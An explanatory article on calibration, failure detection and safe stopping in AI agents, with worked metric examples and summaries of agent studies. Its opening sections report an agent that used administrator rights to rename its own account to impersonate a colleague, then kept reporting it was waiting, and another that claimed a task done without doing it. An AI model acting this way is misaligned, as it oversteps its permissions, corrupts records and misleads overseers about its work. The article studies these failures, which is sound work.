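# Calibration and safe failure in AI agents: recognising when a task has gone wrong and containing the damage

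## What does it mean for an agent to know that it has failed, and to fail safely?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, using tools and reading the results. Each repetition is a step. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one attempt at a task from the first step to the last. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the text that the model reads, runs its tool calls and controls when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the harness and the model together, so a finding about one pairing may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

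Agents now carry out long tasks on real systems, often with nobody reading each step as it happens. Some of those tasks will go wrong. The consequences then depend on whether the agent can tell that it is failing, or at least give a calibrated probability of success, and on how much damage it can do when it can't tell. The mistakes considered here are ordinary errors and carelessness, with no attacker and no intent to deceive.

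### The Alex Turner run

Both problems appear in a failed run that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses as the lead example for its study of 95 others. The run took place in a simulated software firm built to test agents on office work (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024, *TheAgentCompany*). The firm has a code host, a file store and a chat system, and a second language model plays the agent's coworkers.

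The agent's task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner over chat where a code repository was, then clone it and start a server. The agent's chat account had administrator rights, and it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not cloned the repository, and its account still had the false name.

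The log contains 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that these two matter far more than the length of the log. Twice, the agent received results containing evidence that something was wrong.

Xu and colleagues describe a very similar shortcut under the heading "Deceiving oneself", but in their version the agent renamed another user instead of itself. The two descriptions may refer to different runs, or one may contain an error. In both, the agent could not find the person it needed, so it changed the records so that a user had that person's name.

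### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined terms for computer systems in general that can be used to analyse such a run. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

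In the Alex Turner run, the fault was the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. This led to two errors. The company's user records now contained a false name, and after the message went to the wrong person, the agent's context contained the false belief that Alex had received the question. The failure came at the end, when the agent delivered neither a repository nor a server. Avižienis and colleagues classify this sort of fault as deliberate but non-malicious, meaning that an operator acts to get round an unforeseen situation without realising what damage the action may do.

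The distinction is useful because many errors never become failures. An agent that sends a malformed command, reads the error message and sends a correct command has recovered. The distinction also shows what a repair must include. Here, it had to clear the false belief from the agent's context as well as correct the account's name. If only the name had been corrected, the agent would have kept waiting for a reply that nobody was going to send.

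In the same vocabulary, an error is latent until something detects it, and a failure is unsignalled when no warning reaches the user. We can therefore say that an agent knows it has failed if it detects its latent errors and signals the failures it could not prevent. We can use this definition without settling whether a language model knows things in any richer sense.

Such knowledge can show in how the agent behaves straight after something goes wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, includes situations in which the agent's last action had no effect, and a language model grades the agent's next move. An agent scores 2 if it acknowledges that the action did nothing and adapts, 1 if it responds sensibly without any stated reasoning about the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. The middle grade matters because an agent can react to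 a failure it never mentions, so counting only admissions would underestimate how often agents recognise failure. The 81 turns of waiting would score 0 or close to it.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say in its closing report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A false success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. The Alex Turner agent mistakenly believed it was waiting and kept reporting that, but it never claimed to have finished. Xu and colleagues report a clearer case of false success, in which a simulated colleague told an agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi on the frontend team next, and the agent treated the task as done without contacting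 her.

Judging failure requires a standard of correct service, and that standard can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against what the system is for, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users. It can also fail a test while serving the user better. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 did this by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Such faults in a test affect any rate of failure, or of noticing failure, measured with it.

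### Completing a task and stopping safely

Wang and colleagues specify a task in four parts: a condition *G* that the final state must meet, a set *I* of things that must stay true, a set *A* of authorised actions, and a budget *B* of resources. For the Alex Turner task, *G* requires a cloned repository and a running server, and *A* does not include writing to the user directory. An agent completes the task if *G* holds at the end, but completing it within policy also requires that every action belongs to *A* and that the conditions in *I* hold. An agent that renamed itself, reached Alex anyway and started the server would have completed the task but broken the specification.

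In a safe stop, the agent does not complete the task but ends the run in a permitted state, by abstaining or by handing over to a person or another system. In the Alex Turner case, the agent could easily have done this by leaving the account alone, reporting that the chat showed no way to reach Alex, and asking for another route to the repository. The user would have had no server either way, but after a safe stop they would have known this within a few minutes, and nobody would have had to discover and repair a false identity in the company's records.

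An agent can stop and still have failed unsafely. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, and fail-safe if its failures are all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit correct service would have brought. The Alex Turner agent did very little for 81 turns, but only after the harm had been done. Halting early can also do harm. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the usual curves of error against abstention ignore the consequences of abandoning a task midway, with work half done and some steps irreversible.

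Giving up on a hopeless task saves money. When Xu and colleagues compared two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded more often than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model while taking fewer steps and costing less. After reading the logs, they suggested that GPT-4o was better at quitting when a task was clearly beyond it. This evidence is anecdotal and the models are old, but the same logic applies to newer ones. An agent that always stopped would do no harm, but it would also do no work. To be useful, an agent has to stop on the right tasks, which requires some estimate of its own chances of success.

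### Calibration and discrimination

Such an estimate is the agent's stated probability of success. It can be read as a frequency, because a model's output varies from run to run and the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the runs to which it gives probability *p* succeed. For example, 80% of the runs to which it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed.

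Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the confidence score ranks successes above failures, whatever its average level. An agent that reports 0.99 confidence before every success and 0.98 before every failure discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated if half its runs fail.

An agent's overconfidence is its mean confidence minus its success rate. For example, an agent might give five runs a confidence of 0.9, of which three succeed, and another five a confidence of 0.6, of which two succeed. Its mean confidence is 0.75 and its success rate is 0.5, so its overconfidence is 0.25.

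Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts runs into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total runs) × |success rate − mean confidence|

Here the gaps are |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2. Each group holds half the runs, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better:

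Brier = (1 ÷ total runs) × Σ (c − y)²

A success at 0.9 adds 0.01 and a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81; a success at 0.6 adds 0.16 and a failure at 0.6 adds 0.36. The sum is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.305.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

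AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all success–failure pairs

Pairing each of the five successes with each of the five failures gives 25 pairs. In nine of them, the success scored 0.9 and the failure 0.6. Twelve are ties, which count as half, and in the remaining four the failure scored higher. The result is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Now suppose the agent answers 0.5 every time. Half its runs succeed, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.25, better than before. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The agent has improved on two of the three measures, even though its answers no longer distinguish one task from another.

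| Confidence given to the ten runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one five, 0.6 for the other | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for one five, 0.4 for the other | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The last row keeps the agent's original ranking but replaces each number with the success rate of its group. This completely corrects the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot improve how well they rank successes above failures. Anyone with a record of past runs can apply this correction without changing the agent, provided that future tasks resemble past ones.

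A decomposition that Lin and colleagues trace to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows how the Brier score combines the two properties. The score equals a reliability term (the squared calibration gaps), minus a resolution term (how far the groups' success rates spread around the overall rate), plus a term fixed by the overall rate. For the first row, that is 0.065 − 0.010 + 0.250 = 0.305. For the constant answer, the first two terms are zero. The first agent scores worse because saying 0.9 and 0.6 where 0.6 and 0.4 would have been right adds 0.065, while telling the groups apart subtracts only 0.010.

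Which property matters depends on the use. An operator who accepts only the runs marked 0.9 keeps half the work and raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a modest gain that comes entirely from discrimination. If the same operator took the 0.9 at face value and planned for one failure in ten, they would be unprepared for the four in ten that actually occur.

ECE has its own weakness, because its value depends on how the analyst groups the runs. If an agent reports 0.9 confidence on five runs and succeeds on three, then reports 0.5 on five others and succeeds on four, treating these as two groups gives an ECE of 0.30. With all ten runs in one group, mean confidence and success rate are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. Ten runs are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a real agent. Lin and colleagues add that the estimate is biased in small samples and that the choice of groups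 can change which method looks best.

### From single answers to whole tasks

Researchers first applied these measures to language models in question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters, small by later standards, could judge their own answers. The larger models produced well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The results depended heavily on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

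For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was well calibrated across trivia, arithmetic and code, though the models tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question first helped. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. A model trained this way on trivia could still partly separate the mathematics and coding questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated.

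Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that a model could do well on P(IK) by learning which questions are hard for everybody, without knowing anything about itself. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is limited evidence of self-knowledge.

A model answering a trivia question has only the question and what it learned in training, whereas an agent receives new evidence at every step and can revise its estimate of whether it will succeed when a result looks odd. But that evidence comes from tools and web pages that may be stale or wrong, and an early misreading affects everything that follows. Errors at different steps are therefore related, so multiplying the confidence of each step does not generally give the probability that the whole run succeeds. A wrong answer to a question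 also has no effect until somebody acts on it, while an agent acts as it works. Even if it reports its confidence honestly in its final message, the damage may already be done.

Measuring calibration requires a yes-or-no outcome, but even the outcome is less clear-cut for agents. Xu and colleagues divide each task into milestones worth points and count the task as complete only if the agent passes all of them. They also report a partial score, which gives half its weight to the share of points earned and half to full completion, so an agent that earns half the points gets 0.25. Whether that run failed depends on what its user can do with half the work, and an agent that predicts success by one definition will look miscalibrated under another.

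Research on agents has responded with two defences. The first is for the agent or an external monitor to recognise failure early enough for the agent to stop, ask or hand over. The second is to limit the damage from unrecognised failures through narrow permissions, staging that holds actions back until a check has passed, snapshots of saved state, and compensating actions for effects that cannot be undone.

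Even a perfectly calibrated agent needs the second line, because an agent that correctly estimates a 0.9 chance of success on each of a thousand tasks will still fail about a hundred of them. The two lines also depend on different things. Recognition would have saved the Alex Turner run only if the agent or an observer had acted on one of the two results that contradicted the agent's belief. Withholding administrator rights from the chat account would have blocked the renaming whatever the agent believed, but it would not have prevented the 81 turns of waiting.

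## How is calibration measured when a task takes many steps?

At every step of a run, an agent can state the probability that its current action is right and the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for each. An agent has step-level calibration if, among the steps to which it gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* succeed. It has run-level calibration if, among the runs to which it gives probability *p* at any given checkpoint, a fraction *p* go on to succeed. A checkpoint is a point in the run when somebody reads the agent's confidence, such as just after step 5.

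The run-level definition applies to each checkpoint separately, so overconfidence at step 30 cannot cancel underconfidence at step 3. The checkpoints also cover different sets of runs, because nearly every run reaches step 3 but only the long ones reach step 30, and long runs are often the ones going wrong.

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent working needs to know how likely the whole run is to succeed. Methods carried over from question answering mostly estimate how likely each step is to succeed. Multiplying these step probabilities together can give the wrong probability for the run, even when every step probability is correct.

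### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues use a two-step example to prove that an agent can be calibrated at each step while the product of its step confidences is miscalibrated for the whole task. The task succeeds only if both steps succeed. Both succeed if a fair coin that the agent cannot see lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports a confidence of 0.5 has perfect step-level calibration. The product of its two confidences is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time.

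If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails of the same coin flip, each step still succeeds half the time, the agent still says 0.5 for each, and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds. No other way of combining the two numbers would be right under both rules, because the agent states the same numbers under each, while the true probability of success is 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second.

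The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. For two steps with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes,

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time and the correlation between their successes is ρ = 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 from multiplying the two rates. The product is too low when the correlation is positive because failures tend to occur in the same runs, so more runs have no failures. The correlation is probably positive for agents, since one misread file can cause errors in several later steps.

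There is an exact product, which follows from the chain rule of probability:

Pr(all succeed) = Pr(step 1 succeeds) × Pr(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × Pr(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

In the example, the second factor is 0.95, so the product is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The formula holds whether or not the steps are independent, but an agent's stated confidences are not necessarily these conditional probabilities. An early error may not show in the history the agent reads, so its confidence at step 10 may average over runs that are still correct and runs that have already gone wrong. Measuring the conditional probabilities directly requires runs with no error so far, and these become rarer with every step.

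The success rate of a long task depends heavily on whether failures at different steps are independent. If twenty steps each succeed 95% of the time and are independent, the whole run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 90% of such runs, the agent would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time at each step. Without independence, a 95% success rate at every step is compatible with any run-level rate from 0% to 95%. The run-level rate is 95% if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, and 0% if every run fails at exactly one of its twenty steps.

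A general version of the two-step formula shows why long runs are so sensitive. For step *k*, let *p* be its overall success rate, *q* its success rate in runs with no earlier error, *R* the share of runs with no earlier error, and *ρ* the correlation between success at step *k* and a clean record up to that point. Then

q − p = ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R) ÷ R)

The last factor is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still clean and 4/3 when only 36% are, so the same correlation distorts the product four times as much at the later stage.

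Lin and colleagues compared the product of per-step success rates with the actual chance of making no errors. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent does tasks such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many actions remain on a good route to the goal, so the researchers could label a step as correct if it did not lengthen that route. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 0.49 chance of no error, while the actual figure was 0.62. At 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the actual figure was 0.27.

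These products use measured success rates. Multiplying *stated* confidences adds a second error, from overconfidence on each step, which can be much larger. The same researchers gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains in each of four conditions. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, the average product of stated confidences was 0.84, the product of the true success rates was 0.37, and the model got all four questions right in 42% of chains. Overconfidence on single questions, compounded by multiplication, raised the estimate by 0.47, while ignoring the dependence lowered it by 0.05. Positive correlation between steps therefore cannot explain a product of confidences that is far too high, and the step confidences are the place to look for the cause.

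### Retries, recovery and the choice of step label

All of this arithmetic assumes that one failed step ruins the run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly to derive a running product of step confidences. Under that assumption, a run stays invalid once a critical error enters its history, so the probability that it is still valid can only fall.

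Multiplying first-attempt success rates may greatly underestimate how often an agent completes a task, because real agents retry failed steps. Suppose an agent notices every failed step and retries it once, and each attempt independently succeeds 95% of the time. Both attempts at a step then fail only 0.25% of the time, so the agent completes twenty steps with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 0.95, compared with about 0.36 without retries. This example is generous, because real agents miss some failures and can't repeat some actions.

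An agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. In the ALFWorld runs, after the first step that lengthened the remaining route, the agent got the route back to its earlier length in about 60% of cases. But only 10% of the runs containing such an error succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B, and 8% with Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, since the agent had used many of its steps to undo the damage. Harder games probably also produce more early errors, so the low success rate is not purely an effect of the errors.

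The labels so far have been local, meaning that a step counts as correct if it achieves its own immediate purpose. The product rule always holds if a step instead counts as correct when the run can still succeed after it. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, and a repairable mistake no longer counts as a failure. In the second coin example, success at step 1 guarantees that step 2 fails, so step 1 would now count as a failure, and an agent that said 0.5 would no longer be calibrated.

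Nobody can see during a run whether it can still succeed, which is the run-level problem that the step labels were meant to solve. Local labels are easier to observe, but the results depend on which one the researcher picks. With Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the correlation between a correct step and a clean record was 0.035 when "correct" meant not lengthening the route, 0.178 when it meant choosing an action the game allowed, and 0.395 when it meant making strict progress.

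### Scoring the forecast at checkpoints

Researchers can avoid step labels altogether by asking the agent at each checkpoint for its probability that the whole task will succeed, and comparing that with the final outcome. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for this called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It is ordinary ECE computed over checkpoints, each paired with the final outcome of its run:

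TC-ECE = Σ (checkpoints in group ÷ all checkpoints) × |share whose run succeeded − mean stated probability|

A run with 40 checkpoints counts ten times as much as one with four, so the researchers suggest also reporting a version that weights every run equally. They also advise measuring with any rule that stops runs on low confidence switched off, because such a rule would determine which checkpoints exist.

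TC-ECE is weaker than run-level calibration as defined above, because it pools predictions from different steps. Suppose an agent always gives itself a 0.6 chance of success. Of 100 runs, 70 succeed, so the agent is underconfident by 0.1 at step 1. Fifty runs are still going at step 6, and 20 of them succeed, so the agent is overconfident by 0.2 at that step. The two steps together give 150 predictions, 90 of them from successful runs. The pooled success rate is therefore 0.6, which matches the agent's stated confidence, so TC-ECE is zero.

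The signed gap shows this. It measures the agent's overconfidence at a single step, counting only the runs that reached that step, and is negative where the agent is underconfident. In the example, the gaps are −0.1 and +0.2. The signed gap also needs fewer runs than a separate ECE for each step, because it does not split each step's runs into confidence groups.

All the checkpoints in a run share one outcome, so 50 checkpoints from the same run are not 50 independent tests. To estimate the margin of error, the analyst should resample whole runs, drawing them at random with replacement and recomputing the score each time. For each resample, the analyst should also refit any correction that was fitted to the data. In the experiment described next, refitting roughly doubled the margins of error for the fitted methods.

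The other precaution is to compare the agent's confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. If the agent's confidence does not predict success better than this baseline, it adds no useful information beyond how long the run has been going. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and often reveals the result.

### Confidence drifts upwards relative to success

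Lin and colleagues tried the whole procedure on 300 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent, built on the 2024 open model Qwen2.5-32B, could look up an article or give its answer, within a limit of six steps. At each step it stated its probability that the final answer would be correct. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, and its TC-ECE across 954 checkpoints was 0.125. Broken down by step, the picture is quite different:

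| Step | Success rate | Mean stated probability | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration | Runs reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.84 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.62 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 15 |

The agent began underconfident and ended overconfident. In long runs, its stated probability of success fell from 0.84 at step 3 to 0.45 at step 6, but its success rate fell further. The last two rows are based on few runs, but the late gap exceeded the early one in all 5,000 resamples.

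The recalibrated gaps come from isotonic recalibration, a standard way of replacing stated probabilities with observed success rates. It cut TC-ECE to a near-perfect 0.028, mainly by correcting the first three steps, which contain most of the checkpoints. At steps 5 and 6 it made calibration slightly worse, so an operator relying on the corrected score would have been misled in long runs, where a warning would have been most useful.

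Computing ECE separately for each step did not reveal the drift. The worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled figure, but the ratio was typically 2.2 in simulations of a forecaster with perfect calibration at every step, because small groups produce large errors by chance. Steps 5 and 6 had too few runs to be included.

The researchers repeated the HotpotQA test in August 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, and ran the same procedure on ALFWorld with the two small open models. Below, "early" and "late" mean the first and last parts of the step range, which on ALFWorld are steps 1–10 and 41–50.

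| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, and it was overconfident at every step. Its late-run figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Early in a run, some models were overconfident and others underconfident, but in all four combinations the agents became more overconfident as the run went on. Four combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and the only frontier model was tested only on the short task, so these results don't show how a frontier model's calibration changes over 50 steps.

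On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their next action throughout, and slightly more so towards the end, while becoming very overconfident about the task as a whole. Checking one kind of confidence therefore reveals little about the other. One explanation for the difference is that most individual actions in a failing run are acceptable but don't bring the agent closer to finishing the task.

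The step-number baseline gave mixed results. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, it was better calibrated than the agent (TC-ECE of 0.046) and slightly worse at ranking (AUROC of 0.56 against 0.59), but the differences were too small to establish with 300 runs. In the comparison with Gemini, the baseline ranked no better than chance, and Gemini's forecasts did significantly better. On ALFWorld, the baseline was much better at ranking than the agents' forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Llama tended to give higher probabilities of success in runs that would fail, so an operator would have done better to ignore its forecasts.

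Recalibrating Llama's forecasts brought TC-ECE below 0.001, but only because it replaced nearly every forecast with the average success rate across checkpoints. The AUROC was then 0.498, about chance level. The worked example in the previous section used the same kind of constant answer, and here a real agent and a standard method produced one.

### What pooled AUROC mixes together

The step-number baseline does well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early, while failing runs tend to continue to the limit. On the easiest type of task, Qwen3.5-9B took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time; on the hardest, it took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. A run still going at step 45 will almost certainly fail, so the step number is informative by then, but it cannot help anyone choose between two runs that have both reached step 5.

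In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) distinguishes three reasons why confidence may be higher in a successful run than in a failing one. The task may be easy, the checkpoint's position in the run may itself help predict the outcome, or the agent may have noticed that this attempt is going well. All three can raise pooled AUROC, which is computed over all checkpoints together.

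Pooling attempts from different tasks can make AUROC misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds on three of four attempts at an easy task and one of four at a hard task. It reports 0.8 confidence on every easy attempt and 0.3 on every hard one. The four successes and four failures form 16 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in nine pairs, the two are tied in six, and the failure has the higher confidence in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (9 + 3) ÷ 16 = 0.75. But within each task the agent's confidence never varies, so it doesn't indicate which attempts will fail.

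Hathidara therefore changes which checkpoints may be compared:

- Between-task AUROC gives every checkpoint the average confidence for its task. All comparisons inside a task become ties, and only the agent's ability to rank tasks by difficulty can raise the score.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks. Difficulty can no longer contribute, though position still can.
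- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares attempts at the same task at the same step number. This removes both difficulty and position, and leaves foresight about the attempt itself.

The results below come from repeated attempts at 128 ALFWorld tasks by two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Neither model had special training in confidence.

| Comparison | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
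| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.698 |
| Step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.755 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.722 |
| Step number alone, first three steps | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.456 |
| Within tasks, same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.616 |

Step number alone gives an AUROC of 0.82, higher than the agents' pooled 0.74. Within the first three steps, step number no longer helps and the agents still reach about 0.7, but most of that comes from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. When Hathidara compares attempts at the same task in those early steps, the smaller model does slightly better than chance and the larger one does no better than chance.

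The depth-matched scores of 0.63 and 0.62 suggest some real foresight, and their margins of error exclude 0.5. However, they cover all steps, including late ones when a successful attempt may be visibly close to the goal. They also leave out a lot of data, because a within-task comparison requires both a success and a failure on the same task. For the first three steps, only 20 of the 128 tasks qualified for the smaller model and 22 for the larger.

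The right comparison depends on the decision. Between-task discrimination is useful to a manager choosing which tasks to give an agent, even though it reflects task difficulty. Only within-task discrimination helps when deciding whether to abandon an attempt and restart the same task, and a high pooled score is not evidence of it.

### Reducing a run to one number

Many studies avoid checkpoints and summarise each run with a single confidence, which they score with ordinary ECE or AUROC. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of obtaining that confidence. Using the last confidence treats the agent's final judgement as its judgement of the whole run, averaging gives every step equal weight, and taking the minimum treats the run as only as reliable as its weakest step.

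They tested an ordinary agent on 140 tasks in ALFWorld and 140 in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product matching a description. The last confidence separated successes from failures best, with an AUROC of 0.91 on ALFWorld and 0.86 on WebShop. The average reached 0.78 and 0.76, and the minimum 0.67 and 0.61. The order was reversed for calibration, with an ECE on ALFWorld of 0.26 for the minimum, 0.29 for the average and 0.31 for the last confidence. This is probably because an overconfident agent's confidence is higher than its success rate, so any summary that produces lower numbers will tend to be closer to that rate, even if the low number comes from a step that wasn't the problem.

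In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for the last confidence in research tasks, where agents search the web for hard-to-find answers. They tested five open models on three sets of questions and compared six ways to summarise the confidence stated during a run: the mean, the running maximum and minimum, the last value, and the means of the last three and last five values. When the run was complete, none of the others beat the last value, which had an average AUROC of 0.85.

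Halfway through, current confidence scored only about 0.60, and the running minimum, the best of the six at that point, scored 0.62. Statistical models that combined stated confidence with four measures based on the probabilities the language model assigned to the words it produced (token probabilities) did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents often change direction. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, the agent announced at least one new approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence before the last change barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15), but within five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The average or minimum confidence over a whole run therefore includes the agent's confidence in plans it has since dropped.

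The 0.85 needs careful interpretation. It compares runs on different questions, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty. The agent also gives its last confidence when it has an answer or has run out of steps, which makes that confidence closer to an assessment than to a forecast. Someone watching an agent at step 15 can't tell whether it is halfway, because the halfway point can be located only after the run has ended.

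Another weakness of the minimum is that, like the product, it tends to fall as a run gets longer. Suppose that at each step, an agent has an independent 5% chance of reporting a confidence below 0.6, for reasons unrelated to how the task is going. The chance that the minimum falls below 0.6 is then 23% in a run of five steps and 87% in a run of 40. Since failing runs are often longer, the minimum can appear to predict failure when it only reflects the number of steps. Comparing it with the step-number baseline tests for this directly.

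When confidence is measured from token probabilities instead of the agent's own statements, the way scores are summarised over a run can reverse the result. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) scored each action by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then summarised the run by its first, last, lowest or average score. On 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, the first action's score gave an AUROC of 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the average over the run gave 0.73. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first action gave 0.61 and the average 0.38. With so few tasks the margins of error are wide, often 0.1 either way, but a summary chosen because it worked for one model could rank another model's failed runs above its successful ones.

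A developer can fit a summary to past runs instead of choosing one in advance. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this with features drawn from the whole run. This requires past runs with known outcomes, and the fitted summary still has to pass the same tests by position and by task. Without such runs, the last stated confidence is the best-supported choice for judging a finished run. For a run still in progress, none of these summaries has yet proved much better than the agent's current confidence, which is itself weak.

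## Can agents predict their own success before, during and after a task?

A developer can ask a coding agent to estimate its probability of success before it starts a task, while it works, or once it has a solution. If the estimates were good, the first would show which tasks to hand over, the second when to stop a run early, and the third which solutions a person should check.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested all three on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose fixes change 107 lines of code across four files on average. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. One copy of a model attempted the task, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. What the second copy could see depended on the stage:

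- Before the attempt, it read the description of the problem and explored the code, but could not change or run anything.
- During the attempt, it read the record of the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's eventual length.
- After the attempt, it read the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and explored the code with the patch applied. It still could not see test results.

In a variant of the last stage, the prompt told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

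| Model (success rate) | Stage | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
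| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
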